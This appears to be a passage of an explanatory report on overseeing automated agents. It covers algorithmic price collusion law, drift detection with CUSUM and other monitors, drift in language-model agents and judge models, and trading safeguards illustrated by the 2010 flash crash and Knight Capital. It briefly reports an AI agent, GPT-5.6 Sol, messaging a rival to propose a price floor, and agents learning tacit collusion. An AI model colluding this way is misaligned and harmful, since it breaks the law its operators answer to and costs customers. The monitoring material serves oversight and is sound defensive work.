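Shared software is harder to judge because competitors can coordinate through a supplier without speaking to each other. The main US case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice argued that the software used confidential data from competing landlords. Under the settlement the department announced in November 2025, RealPage's software may not use competitors' non-public data to calculate a rent, and the company may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old. RealPage must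 also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. Keppo and colleagues think their result on unequal data, where the lift fell from 22% to 7%, supports the theory behind the case.

Some US states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has prohibited using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing others to adopt the prices such an algorithm recommends. The law defines these algorithms broadly, as any method used by two or more people that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. In 2025, New York passed a law aimed specifically at software that coordinates residential rents.

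In the EU, the leading judgment on shared software is *Eturas*, from 2016. The operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system sent agencies a message about limiting online discounts to 3%, then built the limit into the system. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court may presume that agencies which knew of the message colluded, unless they took a step such as publicly objecting to it or reporting it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors add that a firm controls its pricing algorithm much as it controls an employee, so it is liable for what the algorithm does.

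A firm whose agent messages a rival to propose a price floor, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, is therefore in serious legal danger even if no employee knew about it. The danger is probably much smaller if the agent only learns that undercutting rivals is never profitable, although customers may lose just as much. US officials have warned firms not to rely on this difference. Daniel Glad, a senior official responsible for criminal competition cases, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues).

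### What an overseer can measure

A firm can start by comparing its margin (price minus cost) with the margin at the approved baseline. In the two-shop example, the margin nearly doubles, from 47 cents at the competitive price to 92 cents at the monopoly price, while the price rises by only 31%. The margin also reflects changes in cost, which the price alone doesn't. Checking what the agent does after a supplier lowers its prices is particularly useful, because an agent under competitive pressure should pass on much of the saving.

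Margins don't show who is responsible. Lee and Park point out that tests of market outcomes need data from the whole market and may not identify the agent that caused the problem. A firm sees only its own costs, and a regulator usually sees neither the agents nor their instructions. The manager reviewing the margin may also earn a bonus on it, so the reviewer should probably be someone whose pay doesn't depend on the result, such as a compliance officer.

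A firm can test its agent's response to undercutting without touching the live market. It copies a stored history, changes the copy so that a rival cuts its price by 10%, and runs the agent many times on both versions. If the agent lowers its own price by about a third as much, it is behaving like a seller that maximises current profit. If it matches or exceeds the cut, rivals will learn that undercutting is pointless. Such an agent looks competitive in a log because it matches every discount, so the firm has to measure the size of the response.

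The firm should vary the size and length of the price cut, since Tran and Yu note that a one-period test can miss an agent that punishes only large or persistent cuts. It can also repeat the test with every price and cost multiplied by ten. If the agent's markup as a percentage of cost changes, the agent is reacting to the size of the numbers in its prompt, and its high prices need an explanation other than collusion.

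A firm has no access to its rivals' agents, so it can test them only with a real price cut. It could lower its price for a week in some towns, leave it unchanged in similar ones, and compare how rivals respond. This costs revenue and may start a price war, and the results will be noisier than those from a copied market.

Comparing markets can show whether competition has weakened. The German study in effect compared places where no station, some stations or every station had adopted pricing software, and margins increased only in the last group. A retail chain could make a similar comparison between towns where its main rival also uses software and towns where the rival still sets prices by hand. The two kinds of town may differ in other ways, so the change in margins over time is more informative than their level. The comparison also has to run long enough for an effect to appear. Margins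 at the German petrol stations took about a year to start rising, so a three-month trial would have ended before the increase began.

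## Detecting drift before the outcomes arrive

Few organisations can wait a year for margins or other slow outcomes to show that an agent no longer works as it did when they approved it. Some changes appear sooner in other records, such as the readings the agent receives, the size of its adjustments, or its answers to a fixed set of test cases. Which record to watch depends on what is drifting.

### Four kinds of drift

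Drift can occur in the inputs, in the effect of an action, in the sensor or in the agent's own behaviour. The table gives an example of each for an insulin agent.

| What changes | Example | Signal that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The person starts working nights and eats at different times | Meal times and glucose patterns differ from those at approval |
| Effect of an action | The person becomes less sensitive to insulin | Each unit lowers glucose by less than before |
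| Sensor | A new batch of sensors reads 15 mg/dL too low | Finger-prick tests are consistently higher than the sensor |
| Agent's behaviour | A software update makes corrections larger | The agent gives different doses when someone replays old readings |

An overseer can check the inputs, the sensor and the agent's behaviour without waiting for any outcome. A change in how adjustments affect outcomes is harder to detect, because the outcomes may be months away and every input can still look normal. Machine-learning researchers call this "real" or "concept" drift, and call a change in the inputs alone "virtual" drift.

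### The cumulative sum test

Drift is usually small compared with the ordinary variation in a reading, so a single reading rarely reveals it. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations until they are too large to be chance:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) is greater than h

Here x(t) is how far reading t lies above its normal level, measured in standard deviations. The test subtracts an allowance k from each reading, so ordinary variation tends to bring the sum S back down. The test keeps S from going below zero so that a long run of low readings can't hide a later rise. The alarm level h sets how much evidence is needed to raise an alarm. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook on quality control, suggests setting k to half the shift that the overseer wants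 to catch quickly.

Suppose an overseer tracks the total daily insulin dose an agent sets, with k = 0.5 and h = 4, and the dose rises from day 5.

| Day | Reading x | x − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 3.0 |
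| 10 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

The alarm comes on day 10, although no reading is even two standard deviations above normal. The sum was last at zero on day 2, which suggests that the change began soon after. The textbook's estimate of the shift is k + S/n, where n is the number of readings since that zero. Here that is 0.5 + 4.2/8, or about one standard deviation.

This version finds only increases. To find decreases as well, an overseer runs a second sum with the signs reversed.

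### How long detection takes

A lower alarm level detects real changes sooner but raises more false alarms. The figures below are average numbers of readings until an alarm. The CUSUM figures use k = 0.5 and come from tables published by SAS, a statistics software company. The other figures are for a simple three-sigma limit, which raises an alarm when any one reading is more than three standard deviations from normal. Most of these come from the textbook, and the one for the smallest shift comes from JMP, a statistics program.

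| Test | Until a false alarm | To detect a shift of 1 SD | 0.5 SD | 0.25 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM for increases only, h = 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 27 | 77 |
| CUSUM for increases only, h = 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 38 | 142 |
| CUSUM in both directions, h = 4 | 168 | 8.4 | 27 | 74 |
| CUSUM in both directions, h = 5 | 465 | 10.4 | 38 | 139 |
| Three-sigma limit in both directions | 370 | 44 | 155 | 281 |

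Watching for shifts in both directions halves the time to a false alarm, because either sum can trigger one. The three-sigma limit takes about four times as long as CUSUM with h = 5 to detect a shift of one standard deviation, even though it raises more false alarms. But the three-sigma limit is slightly faster for sudden shifts of three standard deviations or more, and the textbook notes that people often run the two together for this reason.

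These averages assume that readings are independent and normally distributed. An agent's readings often aren't independent, because successive readings reflect several of the same past adjustments. High readings then tend to follow one another, and false alarms come sooner than the table shows. An overseer can set h more reliably by running the test on the agent's records from a period when everything was known to be working.

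A slow drift takes longest to detect because the test does not count deviations below the allowance. Without random variation, an upward drift of 0.05 standard deviations a day takes 10 days to reach k = 0.5, and S passes 5 on day 24. At 0.01 a day, the drift takes 50 days to reach k, and the alarm comes on day 82. The slower drift also does more damage before the alarm, with daily deviations that add up to 34 standard deviations, compared with 15 for the faster one. Random variation usually brings the alarm forward somewhat. The free software described in *Package ‘spc’* (Knoth, 2024) calculates average detection times under gradual drift.

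A smaller allowance helps to detect small shifts. With k = 0.25 and h = 10, a one-sided test takes 125 readings to detect a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, instead of 142, and goes 2,072 readings between false alarms instead of 931. But it needs 14 readings instead of 10 to detect a shift of one standard deviation. This is probably a good tradeoff for an agent that makes small adjustments for years.

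The outcome delay adds to all these detection times. Suppose a shop records, for each week's customers, how many return within 13 weeks. With a one-sided test and h = 5, a fall of one standard deviation takes about 13 + 10 = 23 weeks to detect. Measuring more often would shorten the 10 weeks but not the 13. A fall of a quarter of a standard deviation takes 13 + 142 = 155 weeks, or three years, during which a weekly pricing agent would make 155 more changes. *What Changed?* (2026) confirmed the effect of delay in an experiment with a different detector. When the true outcomes arrived 1,000 or 2,000 samples late, the detector found a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes at sample 2,300 or 3,300, instead of 1,300. The delay did not affect detection of a change in the inputs, which needs no outcomes.

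### When outcomes arrive late, or only for some cases

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that in fraud detection, true outcomes (called "labels" in machine learning) arrive 30 to 180 days after the decision, so a model runs without supervision for months before anyone can score its decisions.

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated what a supervisor would see during such a delay. They built a statistical model of survey data on mental health in the technology industry and used it to test a classifier that predicts who seeks treatment. Over about 33 simulated days, they gradually halved the strength of the relationship between treatment and how much a condition interferes with work. The share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%. Three kinds of test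 on the data gave no useful warning. One raised occasional alarms, but these began while the drift was still tiny and did not become more frequent as it grew.

A monitor that compared predictions with true outcomes did better, but only if the outcomes came quickly. It first raised an alarm at step 6 of 20 with no delay, at step 10 with a week's delay, and not at all within the simulation with a month's delay. The alarm at step 6 was partly luck, because accuracy recovered at the next step and stayed low only from step 10 onward.

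Lafrance and colleagues therefore suggest looking for weak points before deployment by simulating what happens when one input's relationship to the outcome weakens at a time. Of the classifier's five most influential inputs, only one caused failure when its relationship to the outcome weakened. On average, the classifier failed once that relationship had lost about a third of its strength (95% interval 21% to 44%). An overseer who can collect only a few early outcomes could use such a test to decide which ones to collect.

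According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), outcomes that are merely late still give a correct picture of the past, as long as neither the delay nor which outcomes arrive depends on the agent or on the outcomes themselves. If the agent's decisions determine which outcomes arrive, the estimate is biased and waiting doesn't correct it. For example, a lender learns whether the loans it approved were repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Its software could become far too strict while its record of repaid loans kept improving. The usual remedy is to seek outcomes for a random sample, for example by approving a few randomly chosen applicants whom the software would have refused.

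Some methods estimate a model's accuracy without waiting for outcomes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, lists techniques that rely on the model's own uncertainty or on a second model that predicts errors. The simplest technique assumes that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model makes 1,000 decisions with 90% confidence in each, the estimate is that 900 are right. If the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed and only 750 are right, the model's confidence may still be 90%, which leaves the estimate at 900. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that estimates of this kind typically overstate performance during such a change, which is when an overseer needs them.

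### Frequent checks without constant false alarms

Inputs are available immediately, so many organisations test them every day, which produces false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with census data in which nothing changed. One test was the population stability index, a common measure in finance that divides data into bins and compares each bin's share with its share in a reference period. With 50 records a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days, and with 100 it did so on 29. With 200, it raised an alarm on an average of 1.6 days. A sample of 50 spread over ten bins has only about five records in each, so the shares vary a great deal by chance.

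The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions without bins, raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30 on average and detected the largest real shift on up to 90% of days. Singh also says that a stricter threshold reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables show the same counts with and without it. The result for small samples matters most here, because an agent that manages one patient or one shop may never produce 200 comparable records in a day.

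Very large samples cause a different problem, because a test can detect differences too small to matter. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* cites a study of supply chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the changes was important in practice. Someone still has to check whether a change detected in the inputs does any harm.

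Repeated testing creates false alarms even when each test is sound. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied to 20 independent batches, has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^20). In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated a standard 5% test after every new observation, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the sequences in which nothing had changed.

Newer methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks. They work like a series of bets. The overseer starts with one imaginary dollar and bets on each reading that scores have fallen, at odds that are fair if nothing has changed:

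W(t) = W(t−1) × (1 + λ × (m − x(t)))

Here W is the money, m is the usual average score, x is the new score on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the size of the bet, which the overseer chooses before seeing the score. If scores still average m, the bets neither gain nor lose on average, and the chance that the dollar ever becomes $10 is at most one in ten. The overseer can therefore raise an alarm at $10 with at most a 10% risk of a false alarm over the agent's whole life. If the usual score is 0.7, λ is 1 and every new score is 0.6, the money grows by 10% each time and passes $10 after 25 readings. CUSUM has no such guarantee, since it always gives a false alarm eventually. But the bets may lose money during a long quiet period, and after a later change they must win it back before the overseer raises the alarm.

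*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar guarantee when true outcomes are scarce. The method uses a model to predict the missing outcomes, then uses the few true ones to correct the estimated failure rate. Suppose the model predicts a 4% failure rate for 10,000 cases with unknown outcomes, and a 5% rate for 200 other cases where the true rate is known to be 7%. The corrected estimate is 4 + (7 − 5) = 6%. The guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, though poor predictions make detection slower.

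The method still needs some true outcomes in every round. If they arrive three months late, it can only describe the agent as it was three months ago. It also compares the average since monitoring began with the original level, so a long good record can delay an alarm. If an agent fails 4% of the time for 50 weeks and 8% afterwards, the running average takes 17 weeks after the change to rise by one percentage point, even with perfect data.

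### How good control hides drift

An agent that does its job well can hide drift by keeping the outcome steady. Suppose a treatment loses 2% of its remaining effect each week, and the agent raises the dose just enough to compensate, up to a limit of 150% of the original dose. After t weeks the necessary dose is 1/0.98^t times the original, so it reaches the limit after about 20 weeks.

| Week | Effect of each unit | Dose | Outcome |
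|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 90% | 111% | 100% |
| 10 | 82% | 122% | 100% |
| 15 | 74% | 135% | 100% |
| 20 | 67% | 150% | 100% |
| 25 | 60% | 150% | 91% |
| 30 | 55% | 150% | 82% |

The treatment weakens at a constant rate, but someone who watches only the outcome sees five months of perfect results and then a sudden failure, when it is too late for the agent to respond.

The dose shows the problem much earlier than the outcome does. If the dose normally varies by 5% from week to week, CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 raises an alarm in week 6, leaving random variation out of the calculation. The same test on the outcome raises one in week 26, assuming the outcome varies by the same amount. If the overseer watches a measure that takes another eight weeks to appear, the alarm comes in week 34. An overseer therefore needs to monitor both the outcome and the agent's effort,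 meaning how much intervention it takes to hold the outcome steady. For a pricing agent, effort might be the average discount needed to keep sales level.

Kennaway's simulated controller hid a disturbance in the same way. Some factories build this effect into their monitoring. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes automated processes that run CUSUM, estimate the size of the shift when the alarm sounds, and change a machine setting to cancel it. In its example, the average rises from 50 to about 55.2, so the process lowers it by 5.2. Each correction puts the product back on target and ends the alarm. A machine that is wearing out could be corrected many times without making a bad part, and only the running total of corrections would reveal the wear.

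Overseers should also track how much of the permitted range the agent has left. In week 10 of the example, it has used 22 of its 50 percentage points. A straight line through the first ten weeks would predict that it reaches the limit in week 22, about two weeks too late, because the dose rises faster as the treatment weakens. Overseers should treat such a forecast as the latest date the agent will reach the limit.

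Rising effort doesn't show the cause. An insulin agent's effort could rise because the patient is growing, the infusion set is leaking or a sensor is faulty, and the overseer has to check for each of these separately.

### Drift measures for language-model agents

With a language model, the drift is more likely to be in the agent's own behaviour, as the goal drift experiments showed. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) points out that human ratings of whether an agent still behaves as intended are a late signal, because people notice the change only after it has been under way for some time. Several 2026 papers propose earlier signals but have little evidence from agents in real use.

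*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures into an Agent Stability Index, where 1 means perfect stability. The measures include how consistently the agent answers similar questions, which tools it uses, how well several agents agree, and how often people have to correct them. The index compares recent behaviour with the first 20 interactions. It signals drift when it falls below 0.75 in three successive windows of 50 interactions.

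All of Rath's results come from simulation. Across 847 workflows, the index first showed detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 87% in stable systems but 51% in systems that had drifted. Combining three countermeasures reportedly reduced drift by 81.5%. These numbers depend on how Rath programmed the simulated agents to behave, so they aren't evidence of how often or how fast real agents drift, or of how well the countermeasures would work on them.

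The index is also a poor fit for an agent that makes small adjustments. Of its 12 measures, the closest to a change in dose or price covers the values the agent passes to its tools. This measure makes up a third of a group with a weight of 0.25, so it contributes about 0.08 to the total. If it fell from 1 to 0 and the other 11 stayed perfect, the index would be 0.92, far above the alarm level. An overseer would do better to watch the dose or price directly.

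*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes a system called RiskGate that compares an agent's recent mix of actions with a reference mix. RiskGate measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all types of action, where p is an action's recent share and q its reference share. Suppose an agent used to hold the price 80% of the time, raise it 10% and cut it 10%, and now holds it 70%, raises it 25% and cuts it 5%. The divergence is 0.10, compared with zero for an unchanged mix.

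Comparing an agent's mix of actions over time can reveal a new habit, but not that the effects of an old one are accumulating. An agent that raises a price by 1% every week has the same mix of actions in December as in January, so the divergence stays at zero while the price rises 68%. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet tested RiskGate empirically. They argue that drift becomes dangerous within hundreds of operations, citing Rath's median of 73 interactions. They put this figure under a heading about "observed data", although they also say it comes from a simulation. Readers who see the number elsewhere could easily mistake it for a measurement of real agents.

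Firmer evidence comes from 95 real failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. In 31% of them, something flagged a deviation but no response removed the error from the agent's working state, so earlier detection alone would not have been enough in those runs.

An overseer can check more directly by comparing the current agent with the approved version on stored situations, as a trading firm can do after recalibrating a model. The overseer can repeat this regularly, run CUSUM on the average difference in doses or prices, and get a result the same day. The test should include the agent's accumulated notes and message history.

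### When the judge drifts

Many organisations use a second language model as a judge to score an agent's work long before the real outcome is known. A fall in the scores can mean that the agent got worse or that the judge changed.

Providers often replace judge models with newer versions, which can be more lenient even though users tend to assume they are stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three upgrades on a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on specially prepared test cases, but the difference was small and uncertain on ordinary ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% differed from the previous version's. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal,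 so someone who read a few of its reviews would have found nothing wrong.

Each fault needs a different response. If all the scores have moved by a similar amount, the overseer can adjust the scale. If the ranking has changed, no adjustment restores it, so the new judge has to score the old cases again. If the judge no longer separates good work from bad, the overseer shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 scores on test cases are enough to identify the fault. Their rule also gave the matching diagnosis for two later pairs of commercial models. The test cases need to come from the same kind of work the judge will score, because Mistral Small 3.2 could still tell good from bad in code reviews.

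Li's method is meant to detect such changes while the agent is in use. The overseer keeps a fixed set of answers that people have scored and has the current judge score some of them again at regular intervals. The agent's work can't affect these old answers, so if their scores change, the judge must have changed. Li tested this on sequences of 1,200 answers with a change after the 300th. The changes to the judge were real, but Li constructed the sequences and created the declines in quality by selecting worse answers.

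When a newer, more lenient Gemini model replaced the judge, the method identified the change in all 60 runs with chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 with text summaries. It never attributed the change to the system that wrote the answers, but Li acknowledges that this was partly by design, because the main monitor checked only for falling scores. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores of good answers. In that test, the method identified the wrong cause in 10 of 120 runs with chatbot answers and in none with summaries.

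These results required 200 fixed answers, with one scored again after every five new ones. With 50 fixed answers and one check in 20, when the judge was made artificially harsh, the method wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs. Even the setup with 200 fixed answers found only 41 of 60 real declines in the chatbot's answers. When both monitors raise an alarm at about the same time, the method always attributes the problem to the judge, so the overseer still has to check the agent once the judge is working again.

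Testing a judge on fixed answers also can't reveal every failure. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can start to disagree with people when it sees different kinds of cases. It would still score the fixed answers correctly, so the test would find nothing wrong. To catch this, people also need to score a small random sample of the agent's recent work and compare their scores with the judge's.

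## Automated trading: limits, halts and the cost of stopping

Having people score a sample of an agent's recent work takes hours at least, and a faulty trading program can send millions of orders in less than an hour. Trading firms and exchanges therefore rely heavily on automatic limits and halts. These stop many faults, but they can also leave a firm with positions it didn't want or a market with too few buyers.

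### How an algorithm splits a large order

Suppose buyers will take 1,000 shares at $10.00, another 1,000 at $9.99, and so on down in one-cent steps. Someone who sells 10,000 shares at once uses up the ten best bids and gets an average of $9.955 per share. An execution algorithm gets a better price by splitting the order, called the parent order, into many small child orders and waiting for new buyers to appear between them.

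Algorithms differ mainly in how they set their pace. The simplest sell equal amounts in equal periods. Others follow the volume the firm expects over the day. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by a standards body whose members are market participants, gives an example in which AI models forecast prices and volumes while ordinary code splits the order. Another kind sells a fixed share of the actual trading volume, on the assumption that a busy market can absorb more.

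Fills, the confirmations that child orders have traded, are the only feedback that arrives almost at once. Market impact, or how far the selling itself moved the price, takes longer to estimate because nobody can observe what the price would otherwise have been. The profit or loss on a position is final only when the firm closes it, and findings of market abuse or weak controls can take a year or more.

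### The sell programme of May 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. The two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), jointly investigated it. Their findings, included in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, focus on a large investor that began selling 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. These contracts track the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

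The investor's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, the same investor had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using manual trading and algorithms that also considered price and time.

A target of 9% sounds modest, but the algorithm's own selling raised the volume it was following. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within moments, bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. A simple model shows the effect. Let V(t) be the volume in minute t, B the volume that would trade anyway, and m the number of times other traders resell each contract the algorithm sells:

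V(t+1) = B + 0.09 · (1 + m) · V(t)

If 0.09 · (1 + m) is below 1, volume settles at B / (1 − 0.09 · (1 + m)). The table assumes B is 10,000 contracts a minute.

| Resales of each contract | Total volume per minute | Algorithm's sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,989 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 21,739 | 1,957 | 38 minutes |
| 8 | 52,632 | 4,737 | 16 minutes |
| 11 or more | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | No settled pace |

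The algorithm sells 9% of the volume in every row, but its selling speed varies almost fivefold. Resales increase the volume without adding anyone who wants to keep the contracts.

By 2:45 p.m. the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts and prices were falling fast. A safeguard at the futures exchange, CME, then paused trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), CME's executive chairman, testified that the market reopened at 1056.75 and rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes. The algorithm sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts after the pause, mostly as prices recovered. The pause worked even though the algorithm kept selling, apparently because it gave buyers time to return.

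CME disputed the emphasis on this one investor, saying the investor made less than 5% of all sales during the steepest part of the fall (quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010). *The Flash Crash*, a study based on the exchange's detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders hadn't caused the crash and had traded much as they did on the three previous days. It describes a large, brief imbalance between long-term sellers and buyers, which other traders absorbed only at a far lower price. None of this rules out an important role for the sell programme. When many trades are resales of the same contracts, a seller with a small share of total sales can have a much larger share of the selling that somebody has to absorb.

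Whoever chose the algorithm's settings before 2:32 p.m. was best placed to prevent the problem. A minimum price would have paused the sale during the fall, and a cap of 250 contracts a minute would have spread it over five hours. After that, someone watching the sale had about 13 minutes to slow it before the exchange stepped in. CME Group (2010) reported that its credit controls, order-size limits and price bands all worked as designed that day. But a limit on the size of each order offers little protection against an algorithm that sends only small orders.

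### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost over $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router contained an old function called Power Peg, which sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order had been filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code and didn't retest the function. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

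On August 1, customers' orders reached that server and turned the old function on. The function had no working counter, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but didn't pass this on to the router. The router therefore took no account of trades it had already made, a more extreme version of the mistake most Beer Game players made in giving too little weight to goods on order. From 212 parent orders, it produced over 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. The average trade was about 100 shares, a size that would not have alarmed a reviewer.

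Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss:

| When | What could have stopped it | Why it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | A second technician checking the eight servers | Knight didn't require one |
| 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | Staff acting on 97 automatic emails about a Power Peg error | Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them |
| Just after 9:30 a.m. | A $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | Knight hadn't linked the limit to any control that blocked orders |
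| The next 45 minutes | Someone disconnecting the router | Staff had no procedure for deciding when to do so |

When the orders stopped, Knight held $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold short $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Together, these positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a working $2 million limit would have been triggered in roughly the first second.

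Senior staff noticed the positions when the market opened. But their monitoring tool didn't display the limits or raise alarms, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these had come from. While the router was still running, they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. That turned on the old function there too and made the problem worse.

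Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in live trading. It fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for the August failure, 14 months after it happened.

### What each layer of protection can catch

The first layer is a set of checks before an order leaves the firm. EU rules require five: a price collar, which rejects orders priced too far from the market; a maximum order value; a maximum order volume; a limit on the number of messages; and a throttle on repeated execution. ESMA warned in a February 2026 briefing that applying size limits only to child orders is not enough. It said firms should also check the parent order and compare the running total of child orders with it, so that a looping algorithm can't exceed the original amount.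 This comparison would have caught Knight's fault almost immediately. It wouldn't have helped in 2010, because the investor intended to sell 75,000 contracts and the problem was how fast the algorithm sold them.

Position and loss limits form the second layer. They take account of what the firm already holds, so they can catch a build-up of trades that each look harmless. They also need to count unfilled orders. If a firm holds $1.8 million against a limit of $2 million and has $1 million of buy orders waiting, it could breach the limit without sending anything new. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits that ignored outstanding orders. Loss limits respond later than position limits, since a faulty algorithm can build a large position before the price moves against it.

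The third layer is a kill switch, which cancels unfilled orders and blocks new ones, either for one algorithm or for the whole firm. It can stop a fault that no specific check was designed to catch, as long as a person or an automatic trigger activates it.

Exchanges provide the last layer, since they can pause trading in one product or the whole market. They see everyone's trades but usually react only once prices have moved a long way. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, testified that the Dow Jones index had fallen 9.16% at its low on May 6, which was not enough to trigger the market-wide halt then in force. Price-based halts would also have been an unreliable defence against Knight's orders, which spread across 154 stocks, because the SEC links them to price moves of more than 5% in only 75 of those stocks.

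### When stopping adds to the risk

Stopping an agent prevents new trades but leaves the firm with the positions the agent has already taken. For example, an agent might be buying $10 million of shares and selling $10 million of index futures, so that a gain on one offsets a loss on the other. If an alarm stops it after it has bought all the shares but sold only $4 million of futures, the firm is left with $6 million of shares with no offsetting futures. In this example, the shares are assumed to move with the index, selling them in a hurry costs 1% of their value, and trading futures costs 0.05%.

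| Response after the alarm | Cost of trading | Further loss if the market then falls 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Block all trading and hold the positions | $0 | $180,000 |
| Sell the shares and buy back the futures at once | $102,000 | $0 |
| Block share purchases and sell the other $6 million of futures | $3,000 | $0 |

Blocking every order after a software fault leaves the firm exposed to market moves on the positions it already holds, even though it looks like the safest choice and costs nothing at first. The cheapest way to reduce that exposure is another trade. The firm shouldn't leave that trade to the agent it has just stopped, so it needs a person or a simple, separate program that can only reduce risk. It also needs an accurate record of its positions, which Knight's staff didn't have on the morning of August 1.

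When Knight stopped the orders, it still held $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. Its $460 million loss was about 7% of that amount, and stopping earlier would have reduced the loss mainly by leaving less to unwind. A faster stop is therefore very valuable, but firms can't assume the incident is over once the orders stop.

Stopping can also harm other people. On May 6, 2010, trading software at many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares paused because prices had moved too far. According to the regulators' joint findings, these pauses gave staff time to assess the risks, and some firms then cut back their trading or withdrew. Each pause was prudent for the firm that made it, but together they removed so many buyers and sellers that some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from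 the shares' values moments before.

The five-second pause in futures had a much better result. It applied to everyone at once, so nobody had to trade while the other side was missing. This is an argument for coordinated halts, but investors can't complete a hedge during one, and some may rush to sell if they see one coming.

### What supervisors now expect

The US market access rule, which Knight broke, dates from November 2010. It requires brokers to block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look wrong in price or size, whether individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. Brokers must review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them.

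Knight went through this process before its failure and concluded that it complied. According to the SEC, Knight's first assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying, because of a drafting error that nobody noticed. An annual review can easily overlook a missing control if reviewers start from a list of existing ones.

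A 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets partly prompted ESMA's briefing, which also contains the warning about accumulated small changes. A later review across the EU found that most firms used pre-trade controls, but that their practices differed and weren't always robust. ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which traders can't override, from soft blocks, which warn traders but let them proceed. Traders shouldn't be able to avoid a hard block by splitting the order. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block require a deliberate step, such as re-entering the order, and that repeated soft blocks trigger an alert to the staff who monitor trading.

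The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function independent of that trader must both monitor trading in real time. ESMA doesn't count the head of the same trading desk as independent. It doesn't count an IT department either, because IT staff usually lack the authority to challenge a trader. At Knight, the technology team was the main group trying to solve the problem.

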